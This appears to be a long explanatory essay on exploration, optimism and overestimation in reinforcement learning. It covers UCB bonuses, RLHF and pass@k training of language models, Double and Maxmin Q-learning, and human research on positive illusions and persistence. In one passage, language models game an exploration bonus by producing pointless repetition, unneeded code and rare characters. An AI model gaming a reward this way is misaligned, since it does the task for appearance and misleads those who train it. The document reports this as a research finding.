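Exploration bonuses are most dangerous when the agent can't undo an action. Suppose a command would delete the only copy of the simulation's output. An agent that is optimistic about everything it hasn't tried would tend to run it, and would discover its mistake only afterwards. R-max's guarantee assumes that the agent can recover from its experiments. Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026) state in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* that exploration is useful only because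 the agent meets similar situations again, and that without retries it should take whichever action it currently believes is best. An exploration bonus therefore makes no sense for an action that would end the agent's chances to retry, and designers need a separate rule to exclude such actions.

### Bonuses in language-model training

Developers train language models with reinforcement learning in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. For problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, a program can supply the reward instead. In both cases the language model learns only from responses it produces, so it may never discover a good response that it is unlikely to write.

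Reinforcement learning can narrow the range of answers a model tries. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) compared the answers two small models gave during training with an equal number from the same models before training. The answers given during training solved problems faster at first, but by the end they had solved fewer problems in total. The models also gave fewer different answers to problems they had never solved. Those problems had produced no reward to learn from, so the narrowing must have spread from the problems the models had solved.

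Giving a bonus for every rare sequence of tokens is infeasible, but Song and colleagues found that the original models gave fewer than 50 different final answers per problem on average. They therefore added a bonus of 1/√N for an answer that the model had already given N times. The models solved more training problems, but their results on new problems did not improve consistently. This is probably because UCB methods assume noisy rewards, so the bonus keeps rewarding the model for repeating a wrong answer, even though one check is enough to show that a mathematical answer is wrong. Song and colleagues then subtracted 0.5 from the bonus, which made it positive for answers that had appeared fewer than four times and negative for those that had appeared more than four times. This version also improved results on new problems.

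Zhang and colleagues count at a finer level, using partly written solutions. Exact repeats are rare, so they estimate the count with a neural network. Each time a partial solution appears, they pair it with a fresh set of random labels, each +1 or −1, and train the network to predict them. The network's best prediction for each position in the set is the average of the labels that have appeared there. After n appearances, that average has an expected square of 1/n, so squaring the output gives an estimate of 1/n. Similar partial solutions produce similar outputs, which lets the network generalise to text it has never seen.

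On the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, this bonus raised the number that a small model solved at least once in 256 attempts from 15 to 18. Average accuracy per attempt rose from 11.2% to 13.4%. The method relies on the fact that adding a token to a text has a known result. An agent that runs programs or searches the web can't predict what comes back, and the method doesn't account for this added uncertainty.

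Models also learn to collect the bonus without exploring anything useful. Zhang and colleagues' model produced pointless repetition, unnecessary code and rare characters only to earn the bonus, and they had to filter these out. *CDE* (2025) caps its bonus at a fixed fraction of the task reward so the bonus can't dominate what the model learns.

In RLHF, some bonuses turned out to have no effect even in theory. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) examined methods that make the reward model optimistic. While the reward model learns to match human choices, an extra term pushes it towards scores that would let some language model do well, measured by expected score minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The reference model is usually the language model before this stage of training. The designers hoped this would make the reward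 model overrate responses that nobody had judged.

Li, Oh and Li proved that with the standard penalty, reverse KL divergence, the extra term does not change what the language model learns. The reward model can satisfy the term by raising its scores equally for all responses to a prompt, which leaves their ranking unchanged. With several other penalties, the term is counterproductive because it favours responses that the reference model already gives often, whereas an optimistic bonus would favour the rarest responses most.

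Their experimental results matched the proof. With the standard penalty, one small model's win rate against its starting version was 78.4% both with the theoretical form of the bonus and with no bonus. Earlier methods had still worked in practice because their programmers had replaced the theoretical formula with approximations that do favour rare responses. Three corrected bonuses gave win rates of 79.7% to 81.0%. The benefit was larger when the researchers trained a model on mathematics problems it had failed to solve in two attempts. On three mathematics tests, the average share of problems it solved within 16 attempts rose from 57% to about 62%.

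*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to explore without inflating any scores. The team, at Google DeepMind, added 100 small networks to a reward model and used their disagreement to measure uncertainty. For each prompt, the language model wrote 16 responses, and the team requested a judgment on the pair for which the networks disagreed most about which response would win. With fewer than 20,000 judgments, the language model did as well as one trained conventionally on 200,000. Part of this gain came from updating the models continually during training, and a larger AI model stood in for the human judges. Even so, the result suggests that a large language model can explore efficiently using an explicit measure of its uncertainty, without anyone having to train 100 full copies of it.

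### Rewarding the best of several attempts

Developers can also encourage exploration by changing the goal, for example to pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

An example from Nishimori and colleagues shows why this goal leads to exploration. An agent is 75% sure that option 1 pays and option 0 doesn't, and gives the reverse a 25% chance. With one attempt, it should always pick option 1. With two attempts and no feedback between them, picking option 1 twice is no better than picking it once. If the agent picks option 1 with probability p each time, its chance of at least one success is

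0.75[1 − (1 − p)²] + 0.25[1 − p²].

This is highest, at 0.81, when p = 0.75, so the agent picks option 0 a quarter of the time, with no bonus and no change to its beliefs. In simulated bandits with ten options, agents that chose this way had about as little regret as those using UCB or Thompson sampling. *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) notes a further advantage over the common practice of rewarding randomness directly, which can pull the agent's final behaviour away from the best available.

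Tong and colleagues proved that an agent planning for the best of two attempts eventually matches the Lai–Robbins minimum, if rewards follow a bell curve and no two options have the same mean. But they found that if the best option had a very unlucky start, the agent could go a long time without trying it again, which is a milder form of the greedy agent's problem.

When developers apply the idea to language models, the attempts are separate answers to one problem. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) shows that training for pass@k amounts to ordinary training with each problem weighted in proportion to the chance that the other k − 1 attempts all fail. For k = 8, a problem the model solves 5% of the time gets about 90 times the weight of one it solves half the time.

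Researchers disagree about whether training a model to succeed in at least one of several attempts (pass@k) harms its performance on a single attempt (pass@1). *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports that such training raised pass@k without lowering pass@1, and concludes that the two goals need not conflict. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary training stayed competitive when the model had very few attempts, while the paper's max@K method did better with more. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains how pass@1 can fall. A model uses the same parameters for every problem, so extra weight on hard problems can damage its performance on others.

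*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) proves, in an idealised model, that when each strategy is the only way to solve some problems, any gain in pass@1 makes some problem harder for the language model. For example, suppose strategy A solves 70% of problems, strategy B solves the other 30%, and the language model uses each half the time. Its pass@1 is 50%, and in 20 attempts it solves almost every problem. If training makes it use A 90% of the time, pass@1 rises to 66% but pass@20 falls to 96%, because the problems that need B now get only a tenth of the attempts. The result doesn't hold if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem. It also assumes that training changes only how often the language model uses each strategy, so it doesn't apply to training that improves the strategies themselves.

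The number of attempts also affects what an honest agent should report. An agent that succeeds on 20% of independent attempts has an 83% chance of at least one success in eight. Both figures are accurate, but if the climate agent has time for only one attempt, it should report 20%. Even with time for eight attempts, the 83% figure is useful to the research group only if someone can tell which of the eight explanations is right.

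## Value estimates that are biased upward

UCB1 deliberately overestimates an option's value by adding a bonus that shrinks with every trial and stays separate from the measured average. A value estimate can also be too high by accident. The excess is then part of the estimate itself, so the agent can't remove it before reporting its chances of success. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, warn against confusing the two, because a bonus goes to options whose value is uncertain, whereas accidental overestimates appear after an update, when the value seems certain.

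If every value were too high by the same amount, the agent would still rank its options correctly. But it would keep working on tasks it should drop, because a stopping rule compares the value of continuing with the resources it would use. The agent would also tell people its chances were better than they are.

### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each action, it moves that estimate part of the way towards a target,

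r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the state the agent has reached, and γ is the discount on later rewards. The maximum is over all the actions a′ available in s′. The agent doesn't know what the best of them is really worth, so it uses its highest estimate.

Maximisation bias is the tendency of the highest of several noisy estimates to be too high, even when each estimate is right on average. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, independently of the other. The higher estimate is −1 only if both are too low, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise it is 1, so it averages 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. If the errors are instead independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages about 1.54 for ten actions all worth 0, and about 2.51 for 100.

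The highest estimate can be biased upward even when the errors aren't independent. Van Hasselt and colleagues considered a state with m equally good actions whose estimation errors sum to zero. If the average squared error is C, the highest estimate is at least √(C/(m − 1)) too high, which is a third for ten actions and C = 1. This holds whether the errors come from random rewards, too little data, or a neural network that generalises badly.

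An agent that plans in words can make the same mistake. Suppose the climate agent drafts ten plans, each with a true 30% chance of success. Its estimates are unbiased, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. It picks the plan with the highest estimate and reports, on average, a chance of about 45%. Because all ten plans have the same chance, a calibrated agent would report 30% for each and treat the differences between its estimates as noise.

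### How the error spreads

Learning one estimate from another is called bootstrapping. Q-learning bootstraps at every step, so an error in one state's estimate spreads to the estimates for all the states that lead to it.

Suppose each state offers ten actions, no action ever earns a reward, so every true value is 0, and each estimate has its own error around its target, again with a standard deviation of 1. In the last state before the task ends, the highest estimate averages 1.54. One step earlier, with a discount of 5% per step, every target is already too high by 0.95 × 1.54, and picking the highest of ten estimates adds another 1.54, for a total of 3.0. The total is about 12 in the tenth state from the end, and on an endless task it approaches 1.54/0.05, or about 31. Errors often shrink as data accumulate, which would keep the totals lower, but in a neural network they may persist because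 correcting the estimate for one state changes the estimates for others.

The upward bias is also larger for states with many actions or very random rewards than for states with few actions and steady rewards, so the agent can prefer the worse state.

Van Hasselt and colleagues looked for this bias in DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, on 49 Atari video games. They compared the network's value estimates during training with the rewards it went on to collect. The estimates were too high in all 49 games. In two, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the scores fell as the estimates rose.

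### Double Q-learning and the lower of two critics

*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) had already proposed a remedy in which the agent keeps two sets of value estimates and uses each new experience to update only one of them, chosen at random. To form a target, the agent picks the action with the highest estimate in one set and takes that action's value from the other. An action that looks good in one set by luck is no more likely to look good in the other. In the example with ten worthless actions, the second set's estimate of the chosen action averages 0, the correct value.

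The method can also underestimate. Suppose one action is worth 1 and another 0, with the same errors as before. The worse action has the higher estimate in the first set 24% of the time, so the second set's estimate averages 0.76, below the true value of 1. The ordinary maximum averages 1.20.

Double DQN applies the idea to neural networks without adding another network. The current network picks the action, and the older copy that DQN already keeps estimates its value. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%, this change raised the median score across the 49 games from 93.5% to 114.7%. Scores fell on some games, including Centipede, which dropped from 63% to 21%. DQN played Pong optimally despite slightly overestimating its future rewards, so inflated estimates do not always lead to bad choices. Because the older copy resembles the current network, the two share many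 errors, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes Double DQN as only a partial remedy. The climate agent would have a similar problem if it used a second run of the same language model to judge the chosen plan.

Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, found this upward bias in systems that control simulated robots. In these systems, one network, the actor, chooses movements, and another, the critic, estimates their value. Training pushes the actor towards movements the critic rates highly, including those it overrates. Using an older copy of the critic helped little, because the actor changed so slowly that the old and current critics stayed nearly the same. Two separately trained critics did better but still overestimated, partly because they learned from the same stored experience.

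Fujimoto and colleagues therefore computed the target from the lower of the two critics' estimates. Their full method, which includes two other changes, outperformed earlier ones on all seven control tasks they tried. The lower estimate can be too low, but they consider this a much smaller problem than overestimation, because the actor avoids underrated actions and the error doesn't spread. Taking the minimum also steers the system toward states whose value it can estimate well, the opposite of what an exploration bonus does, because the lower estimate tends to fall further below the truth where the estimates are noisier.

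### When overestimation helps

An agent that avoids an underrated action may never discover that the action was good. Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-learning*, tested when this matters. Their method keeps N estimates of each action's value, takes the lowest for each action, and then picks the action for which this lowest estimate is highest. With N = 1 it is ordinary Q-learning. If M actions are equally good and errors are spread evenly between −τ and τ, the target's average bias is

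γτ(1 − 2t), where t = [1/(1 + 1/N)] × [2/(2 + 1/N)] × … × [M/(M + 1/N)].

For ten actions, with γ and τ both set to 1, this gives:

| Number of estimates (N) | Average bias |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.00 |
| 8 | −0.40 |

A designer can therefore choose both the direction and the size of the bias. The table keeps τ fixed, but dividing the same data among more estimates makes each one noisier.

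Lan and colleagues compared the methods in a tiny artificial problem. The agent starts in a state with two actions. Going right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Going left leads to a second state with eight actions, each of which gives a random reward within 1 of the average. The average reward was 0.1 in one version and −0.1 in the other, so going left was the right choice only in the first. The agent made a random move 10% of the time.

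When the uncertain region was rewarding, ordinary Q-learning found the best policy fastest, because its inflated estimates drew it to that region, where it had the most to learn. Double Q-learning underestimated the region so much that it settled on a worse policy, and Maxmin Q-learning with two to eight estimates made progress towards the best one. When the region was unrewarding, Double Q-learning was fastest, followed by Maxmin with more estimates, while ordinary Q-learning spent longer in the region. But every method eventually found the best policy in this version. An agent that overrated the region kept visiting it and gathered evidence against it, whereas one that underrated it mostly stayed away.

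This complicates Fujimoto and colleagues' preference for low estimates. When an agent avoids an action it underrates, the error doesn't spread, but the agent can't correct it either. The preference is therefore safest when something else makes the agent explore. Less overestimation doesn't always mean less exploration, however. A neural-network version of Maxmin matched or outperformed its rivals on seven video games, and in the three where it finished clearly ahead, it learned more slowly at first. Lan and colleagues suggest that it may have explored more widely early on.

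### Learning from a fixed dataset

All these agents could try an overrated action and see what happened. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed record of past actions and results, so no new trial can correct an inflated estimate before somebody relies on it.

Suppose a research group has logged 400 attempts with method A, half of them successful, and two attempts with method B, both successful. An agent has to pick one method from the log for all future work. B has the higher average, and an agent free to experiment should try it. But if the log contained 100 methods that each really worked 30% of the time, with two attempts at each, at least one would almost certainly have succeeded both times by luck, and an agent that picked the highest average would pick such a method.

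A pessimistic agent subtracts a margin for uncertainty where UCB1 would add one. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of √(ln 20 / 2n) if the agent accepts a 5% chance of error for each method. The margin is 0.06 for A and 0.87 for B.

| | Attempts | Average | Average minus margin | Average plus margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 400 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Method B | 2 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 1.87 |

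The pessimistic agent picks A, and an optimistic one would pick B.

Bootstrapping makes pessimism more important on long tasks. The maximum in the Q-learning target includes actions that may never appear in the data, and the network can only extrapolate their values. If one value is far too high, it raises the estimated value of every path leading to it. An agent that could act would follow such a path, receive less reward than predicted, and could then correct the estimate, but an offline learner keeps planning around the error. Similarly, in RLHF with a fixed reward model, the language model learns to write whatever the reward model overrates, though the penalty for moving away from the reference model limits this.

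Because it is pessimistic, the agent will never find out whether B was better. Its score of 0.13 is also a poor estimate of how likely B is to work. An agent that began by considering every success rate equally likely would estimate 75%, with high uncertainty.

### Learning more from good news than from bad

Maximisation bias comes from choosing among estimates. A learner can also inflate a single estimate by giving good results more weight than bad ones. Such a learner has two learning rates:

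- if r > Q, then Q ← Q + α₊(r − Q)
- if r < Q, then Q ← Q + α₋(r − Q).

The difference r − Q is the prediction error. When α₊ is larger than α₋, the estimate rises further after a pleasant surprise than it falls after an equally large disappointment. If an option gives a reward of 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, the rises and falls balance when

Q = pα₊ / [pα₊ + (1 − p)α₋].

When the learning rates α₊ and α₋ are equal, the estimate settles around the true success rate, p. If α₊ is four times α₋, the estimate for an option that succeeds 20% of the time settles around 50%. More trials don't remove this excess, whereas an exploration bonus shrinks as trials accumulate.

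It can still raise an agent's reward. Cazé and van der Meer (2010), in *Adaptive properties of differential learning rates for positive and negative outcomes*, simulated agents choosing between two options. When the options succeeded 10% and 20% of the time, the agent that learned more from gains did best. When they succeeded 80% and 90% of the time, the agent that learned more from losses did best. The balance formula shows why, here with one rate four times the other:

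| | Estimates for 10% and 20% | Gap | Estimates for 80% and 90% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns more from gains | 0.31 and 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.94 and 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Learns equally | 0.10 and 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 and 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Learns more from losses | 0.03 and 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.50 and 0.69 | 0.19 |

The right asymmetry widens the gap between the two estimates, so random fluctuations are less likely to make the agent pick the worse option. Pessimism gives the same advantage when success is common, so the benefit doesn't come from optimism itself.

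Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2024), in *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, found a similar pattern by simulating evolution. They ran populations of 1,000 learners for 200 generations, replacing the worst 5% with copies of the best 5% in each generation. In nearly every environment with stable odds, the populations evolved to learn more from gains than from losses. The exception was the richest environment, where the options paid off 45% and 95% of the time and most runs favoured learning more from losses. But the learners had fixed learning rates, so evolution could not produce one that learned quickly at first and then slowed down, as a learner that averages all its results does.

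*A Normative Account of Confirmation Bias During Reinforcement Learning* (Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz, 2022) compares an averaging learner with a biased one in simulations where agents saw the results of both options. The biased agent gave more weight to results that favoured its own choice, whether these were gains for the option it had picked or losses for the other. When agents always picked the option they rated higher, the averaging agent earned about 0.2% more. When choices were partly random, the biased agent earned between 1.6% and 5.5% more, depending on the amount of randomness. The bias compensated for randomness in the agent's choices, so a designer who can reduce that randomness has much less use for it.

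Asymmetric learning has a better justification when failures come from a temporary cause. Suppose two agents are learning a joint action that earns a reward only if both do their part. While one is still experimenting, the other's correct moves usually fail, and an unbiased learner may abandon them. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) describes a form of Q-learning that gives less weight to worse-than-expected results, and reports that this has worked when the agent stores a separate value for every state and action. With neural networks it can make overestimation worse, and it did not improve results in the paper's experiments.

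### Do people learn this way?

In *Behavioural and neural characterization of optimistic reinforcement learning*, Lefebvre, Lebreton and colleagues (2017) had people choose repeatedly between pairs of abstract symbols. Each symbol gave a 25% or 75% chance of winning €0.50. They then estimated the learning rates that best explained each person's choices. Among 50 people, the average rate was 0.36 after good news and 0.22 after bad. In a second experiment with 35 people, where the worse result was losing €0.50, the rates were 0.45 and 0.18.

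The averages combine two different groups of participants. In the first experiment, a single learning rate explained the choices of half the participants better than separate rates for good and bad news. The other half, the optimistic group, had an average rate of only 0.04 after bad news, so they almost ignored it. The two groups picked the better symbol about equally often when there was one. When both symbols won 25% of the time, the optimistic group developed a stronger preference for one of them than the other group did.

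Researchers disagree about how much of this asymmetry is real. People may repeat a choice out of habit, whatever its result, and in a model without a term for habit, this repetition may look like a failure to learn from bad results. *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning* reanalysed data from 20 people who had appeared to learn more from gains. The asymmetry was statistically significant in the original type of model (p = 0.03) but not once the model included a habit that built up gradually (p = 0.88). Twenty people are too few to settle the question, and Hoxha and colleagues cite a later analysis of nine datasets that found evidence of both habit and asymmetry.

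Godara (2025), in *Bias or Optimality?*, found another way the fitting can mislead. He simulated unbiased agents that updated their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and fitting the usual model to their choices showed a bias towards good news. A Bayesian agent that has seen n results from an option moves its estimate by 1/(n + 3) of the next prediction error, whether the news is good or bad. This fraction falls from a third at first to a hundredth after 97 results, so one bad result late in the task hardly changes the estimate, and the agent keeps choosing its favourite option. The usual model assumes constant learning rates, so fitting it to these repeated choices produces a lower rate for bad news.

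Godara's simulations show that the standard method would find a bias in learners who have none, though they don't establish that people are unbiased. The same doubt applies to language models. *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (2024) reports that a language model learning from results in its prompt responded more strongly to good surprises than to bad ones, as people did. That study also fitted two constant learning rates, so a model whose learning merely slowed might have produced the same result.

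### When an upward bias works as exploration

Even if the human asymmetry is real, it is a poor substitute for an exploration bonus, because it mostly inflates the value of the option a person is already choosing. This is the path optimism described for the climate agent. In the earlier example, option A succeeds 50% of the time and option B 60%. A learner with rates of 0.36 and 0.22 that keeps choosing A comes to rate it at about 62%, so it would have no reason to switch even if it knew B's true success rate. The optimistic participants in Lefebvre and colleagues' first experiment also chose less randomly than the others, which the researchers interpreted as less exploration.

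Overestimating the alternatives can be just as harmful as overestimating the current option. *Biased belief updating and suboptimal choice in foraging decisions* examines people who accept or reject offers one at a time, without knowing what will come next. If they learn more from good offers than from bad ones, they expect too much from future offers and reject decent ones. The bias usually does less harm when people compare a fixed set of options, because it raises all the estimates together. An agent deciding whether to abandon a workable approach for something better is more like a person who can't see the next offer than one choosing from a fixed set.

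An upward bias therefore works as exploration when it leads the agent to try something it would otherwise neglect and the result corrects the estimate. Q-learning's overestimation did this when the uncertain region in Lan and colleagues' experiment was rewarding, but only by luck, since the algorithm had no information about whether the region was good. If the climate agent overrates an explanation it can test in an hour, it loses an hour at most. But when the overrated explanation is the one it has pursued since the morning, and the decisive test is six hours away, the bias keeps it from looking at the alternatives and misleads the group in the meantime.

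## What studies of people show about optimism and persistence

An inflated value estimate helps a learning algorithm only in some environments. Taylor and Brown (1988) made a much broader claim about people. In *Illusion and Well-Being*, they argued that most healthy people hold false beliefs about themselves, and that these beliefs make them happier and help them get more done. Most other psychologists who wrote about mental health thought instead that it depended on seeing reality accurately.

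A positive illusion is a belief about oneself or one's future that is more favourable than the evidence warrants. Taylor and Brown described three:

- Unrealistically positive views of oneself. Most people think good traits describe them better than they describe the average person, and in one study students rated themselves more favourably than observers did.
- Exaggerated perceptions of control. People think they have more influence over dice when they throw the dice themselves.
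- Unrealistic optimism. Most people think they are more likely than their peers to earn a good salary, and less likely to fall ill.

Taylor and Brown reasoned that most people can't be better than average. This is true of the median but not of the mean. If nine drivers have no accidents and a tenth has ten, the mean is one accident, and nine of the ten drivers have fewer than that. Comparing people's ratings of themselves with observers' ratings of them avoids this problem, although observers can be wrong too.

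To show that illusions were healthy, Taylor and Brown looked for links between illusions and the usual criteria of mental health other than accurate self-perception: happiness, caring about others, and productive, creative work. They acknowledged that the evidence on happiness was largely correlational. In one experiment that went beyond correlation, researchers led some people to credit themselves for success and blame the task for failure. These people felt better after both success and failure than people led to do the reverse.

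Taylor and Brown's claim about work matters most for a long-horizon agent. They argued that illusions make people try harder when the odds are poor, and that this persistence succeeds more often than giving up. In their evidence, people with a high opinion of themselves worked harder and longer, but those people may also have been more able. Succeeding more often is also not enough if the extra attempts use more resources than they gain, as they did for the optimist in the stopping model.

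In a footnote, Taylor and Brown conceded that persistence can be harmful when a task is impossible. One study they cited suggested that people with high self-esteem are the most prone to this kind of persistence, while others found that they were the most willing to give up on an unsolvable task if given the chance.

### The dispute over positive illusions

In *Do Positive Illusions Foster Mental-Health*, Colvin and Block (1994) reviewed the logic and evidence for all three illusions and concluded that the benefits remained unproven. In *Positive Illusions and Well-Being Revisited*, published in the same journal issue, Taylor and Brown (1994) replied that others had misapplied their model.

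The main objection is that most studies had people rate both their own qualities and their own happiness. People who rate everything about themselves generously score high on both. If this habit accounts for 18% of the variation in each score, the two scores will correlate at 0.18 even if illusions have no effect on happiness.

Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues (2018) report a correlation between self-enhancement and personal adjustment in *Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment*, a meta-analysis of 299 samples and 126,916 people. Self-enhancement is their term for holding unrealistically positive views of oneself. Personal adjustment means being satisfied with life, in a good mood and free of depression.

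| What the studies compared with self-enhancement | Average correlation | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Personal adjustment, rated by the person | 0.18 | 237 |
| Personal adjustment, rated by others | 0.12 | 29 |
| Personal adjustment, rated by mental health experts | 0.25 | 6 |
| How favourably strangers see the person | 0.11 | 22 |
| How favourably people who know the person see them | −0.04 | 30 |

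All of these correlations except the last differ reliably from zero, but they are small. A correlation of 0.18 accounts for about 3% of the variation in adjustment. Ten studies that followed people over time found that self-enhancement also predicted later adjustment, after controlling for their initial adjustment.

Dufner and colleagues also checked whether self-enhancers were happier only because they were more able. In 25 studies that compared people's views of themselves with an outside standard, such as an IQ test, self-enhancement still had a correlation of 0.20 with self-rated adjustment. This rules out real ability as the main explanation, but a habit of rating oneself generously would still raise both scores.

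Other people's ratings can create the opposite error. Some researchers measured self-enhancement by subtracting friends' ratings of a person from the person's own, and also asked friends to rate the person's adjustment. Someone whose friends dislike them gets low ratings on everything, and so appears both self-enhancing and poorly adjusted. The three studies of personal adjustment that used this method had an average correlation of −0.17, and Dufner and colleagues excluded them from the 0.12 in the table.

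The social effects depend on which traits people exaggerate. People who overrated their competence and assertiveness were seen as more assertive and higher in status (0.21), but as less warm and trustworthy (−0.10). The gain in perceived assertiveness and status was clear among strangers (0.25), but weaker and statistically uncertain among people who already knew them (0.11).

On his blog, Replication Index, the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack disputes even the modest benefits for adjustment. He points out that many of the studies using other people's ratings measured illusions with questionnaires that partly reflect real personality, and that most were too small to detect a correlation of 0.12. One of the best known, by Taylor, Lerner and colleagues (2003), had 92 participants, but only 55 had a friend who supplied ratings. According to Schimmack, it found no significant correlation between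 self-enhancement and friends' ratings of mental health.

Schimmack and Hyunji Kim collected ratings from students and both their parents in 458 families. They measured illusion as a tendency to rate oneself favourably across all personality traits, and well-being by what the three family members agreed on. The two were not significantly related, although illusion was strongly related to people's own ratings of their well-being. The benefit could be an artefact of self-rating, or people could really feel happier in ways their families don't notice.

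None of these results show whether illusions help people achieve anything. Richard Robins and Jennifer Beer examined this question in two studies of college students, which Science News describes in *Self-illusions come back to bite students*. In the first, 360 students worked on a decision in teams of five and then ranked each member's contribution. About a third greatly overestimated their own contribution, and they were the only ones who felt much happier afterwards.

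The second study followed 508 students through college. Some expected far better grades than their school record and test scores justified. These students felt good at first, but their self-esteem and interest in their studies declined each year. After four years they had done no better academically than the others and were no more likely to graduate. Taylor commented that moderate self-enhancement could still be useful for motivation.

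Robins suggests that such students stay engaged only while their results don't threaten their view of themselves. In the stopping model, an agent that expected quick success gave up sooner, which suggests a less personal explanation. A student who expected top grades likewise has more reason to be discouraged by an average grade.

### Experiments that raise people's optimism

Overconfident students may differ from others in many ways, and the ones Robins and Beer studied also scored higher on narcissism. To isolate the effect of optimism, researchers have to change it in people chosen at random. Forsyth, Lawrence and colleagues (2007) tried this in a real psychology class in *Attempting to Improve the Academic Performance of Struggling College Students*. Encouraging weak students to maintain their sense of self-worth made their results worse, though the researchers had expected an improvement.

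*(Too) Optimistic About Optimism* (Tenney, Logg and Moore, 2015) reports the experiments that bear most directly on persistence. It begins with what people believe about optimism. Eighty participants read about people in situations such as investing in a business or having heart surgery, with true chances of success between 65% and 75%. Participants said that someone who needed motivation to work hard should believe the chance was about 8 percentage points higher than it was, but they recommended an almost accurate belief for someone who had to make decisions based on the number. A second group of 83, who estimated the true chances themselves, gave similar advice.

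Another 305 participants judged how much a person's outlook would change a 70% chance of success. They thought that believing the chance was 85% would raise it by about 3 points if the person had some control over the result, and by almost nothing otherwise. They expected pessimism to have a larger effect, and thought that believing the chance was 55% would lower it by about 10 points for someone with control.

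Tenney and colleagues then tested whether optimism improves performance. They gave people a short practice test and told them, at random, that they would probably get either 70% or 30% of the answers right on the real one. In the first experiment, people guessed ages from photographs. The encouraged group expected to get 66% right and the discouraged group 44%. Other participants, the predictors, learned how the experiment worked, including the random assignment, and could win prizes for guessing each group's score accurately.

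The last experiment used *Where's Waldo?* puzzles, in which people search a crowded picture for one small figure. This time, participants were told that they had high or low skill at finding him.

| Task | Actual score, encouraged | Actual score, discouraged | Predicted score, encouraged | Predicted score, discouraged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing ages | 42.7% | 39.4% | 60.7% | 46.5% |
| Mathematics, online | 45.3% | 44.0% | 67.3% | 54.9% |
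| Mathematics, in person | 54.4% | 54.0% | 75.6% | 46.7% |
| Mathematics, online with a control group | 38.4% | 45.0% | 64.7% | 50.1% |
| Waldos found, out of 12 | 5.57 | 5.29 | 8.14 | 6.08 |

Encouragement did not reliably improve performance on any task. The discouraged group did better in the fourth row, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for practice scores, so that group probably happened to be better at mathematics.

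The experiments can't rule out a small benefit. Given how much scores varied, the true effect could be as large as about 9 percentage points for guessing ages and 8 for the first mathematics test. But predictors expected effects of 14 and 12 points. They also overestimated the effect when the researchers told them exactly how optimistic each group was. In another experiment, 135 students saw seven facts about each test-taker, including practice score and time spent, and still gave higher estimates for people from the encouraged group.

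Persistence could make little difference on the age and mathematics tests, because both had a fixed number of questions and the mathematics test also had a time limit for each. On the Waldo test, the 310 participants could give up on any picture whenever they liked. The encouraged group searched for 15.0 minutes on average and the discouraged group for 12.4, a statistically reliable difference. Encouragement made people search about 21% longer, but they found only 5% more Waldos, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

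The encouraged group searched 2.6 minutes longer but found only 0.28 more Waldos. At the discouraged group's rate, the extra time would have yielded about one more. The small gain follows from the stopping model if people find the easy figures first and spend the extra time on pictures where they have already failed. The predictors expected the encouraged group to find two more Waldos, but did not expect it to search reliably longer.

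The tasks in these experiments were online, lasted minutes and offered small rewards. Tenney and colleagues say it would be reckless to conclude that optimism never improves performance, since it may lead people to attempt things they then succeed at. Everyone in the experiments had already agreed to take part, so the results don't show how many people would have refused if they had expected to fail, and in the stopping model pessimism did the most harm through such refusals.

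### Does confidence cause success or follow it?

Self-efficacy is a person's belief in their own ability to carry out a task. People with more of it usually perform better, and *Negative self-efficacy and goal effects revisited* (2003) cites nine meta-analyses in support of the view that self-efficacy improves motivation and performance. But able people have good reason to be confident, so the correlation doesn't show whether confidence leads to good performance or good performance leads to confidence.

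Researchers can reduce this problem by following each person over repeated trials and checking whether they do better than usual when they feel more confident than usual. Sitzmann and Yeo (2013), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of the Within-Person Self-Efficacy Domain*, combined such studies and found a correlation of 0.23 between confidence and performance. When they controlled for a steady trend over time, the correlation fell to 0.06 and was not significant. Someone learning a task gets better and feels more confident with practice, so performance and confidence rise together even if neither affects the other. The correlation between past performance and later confidence was larger, at about 0.4.

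*Revisiting the Within-Person Self-Efficacy and Performance Relation* reports the same pattern in classroom exams and a computerised learning task. People became more confident after doing well, but greater confidence did not lead to better results the next time.

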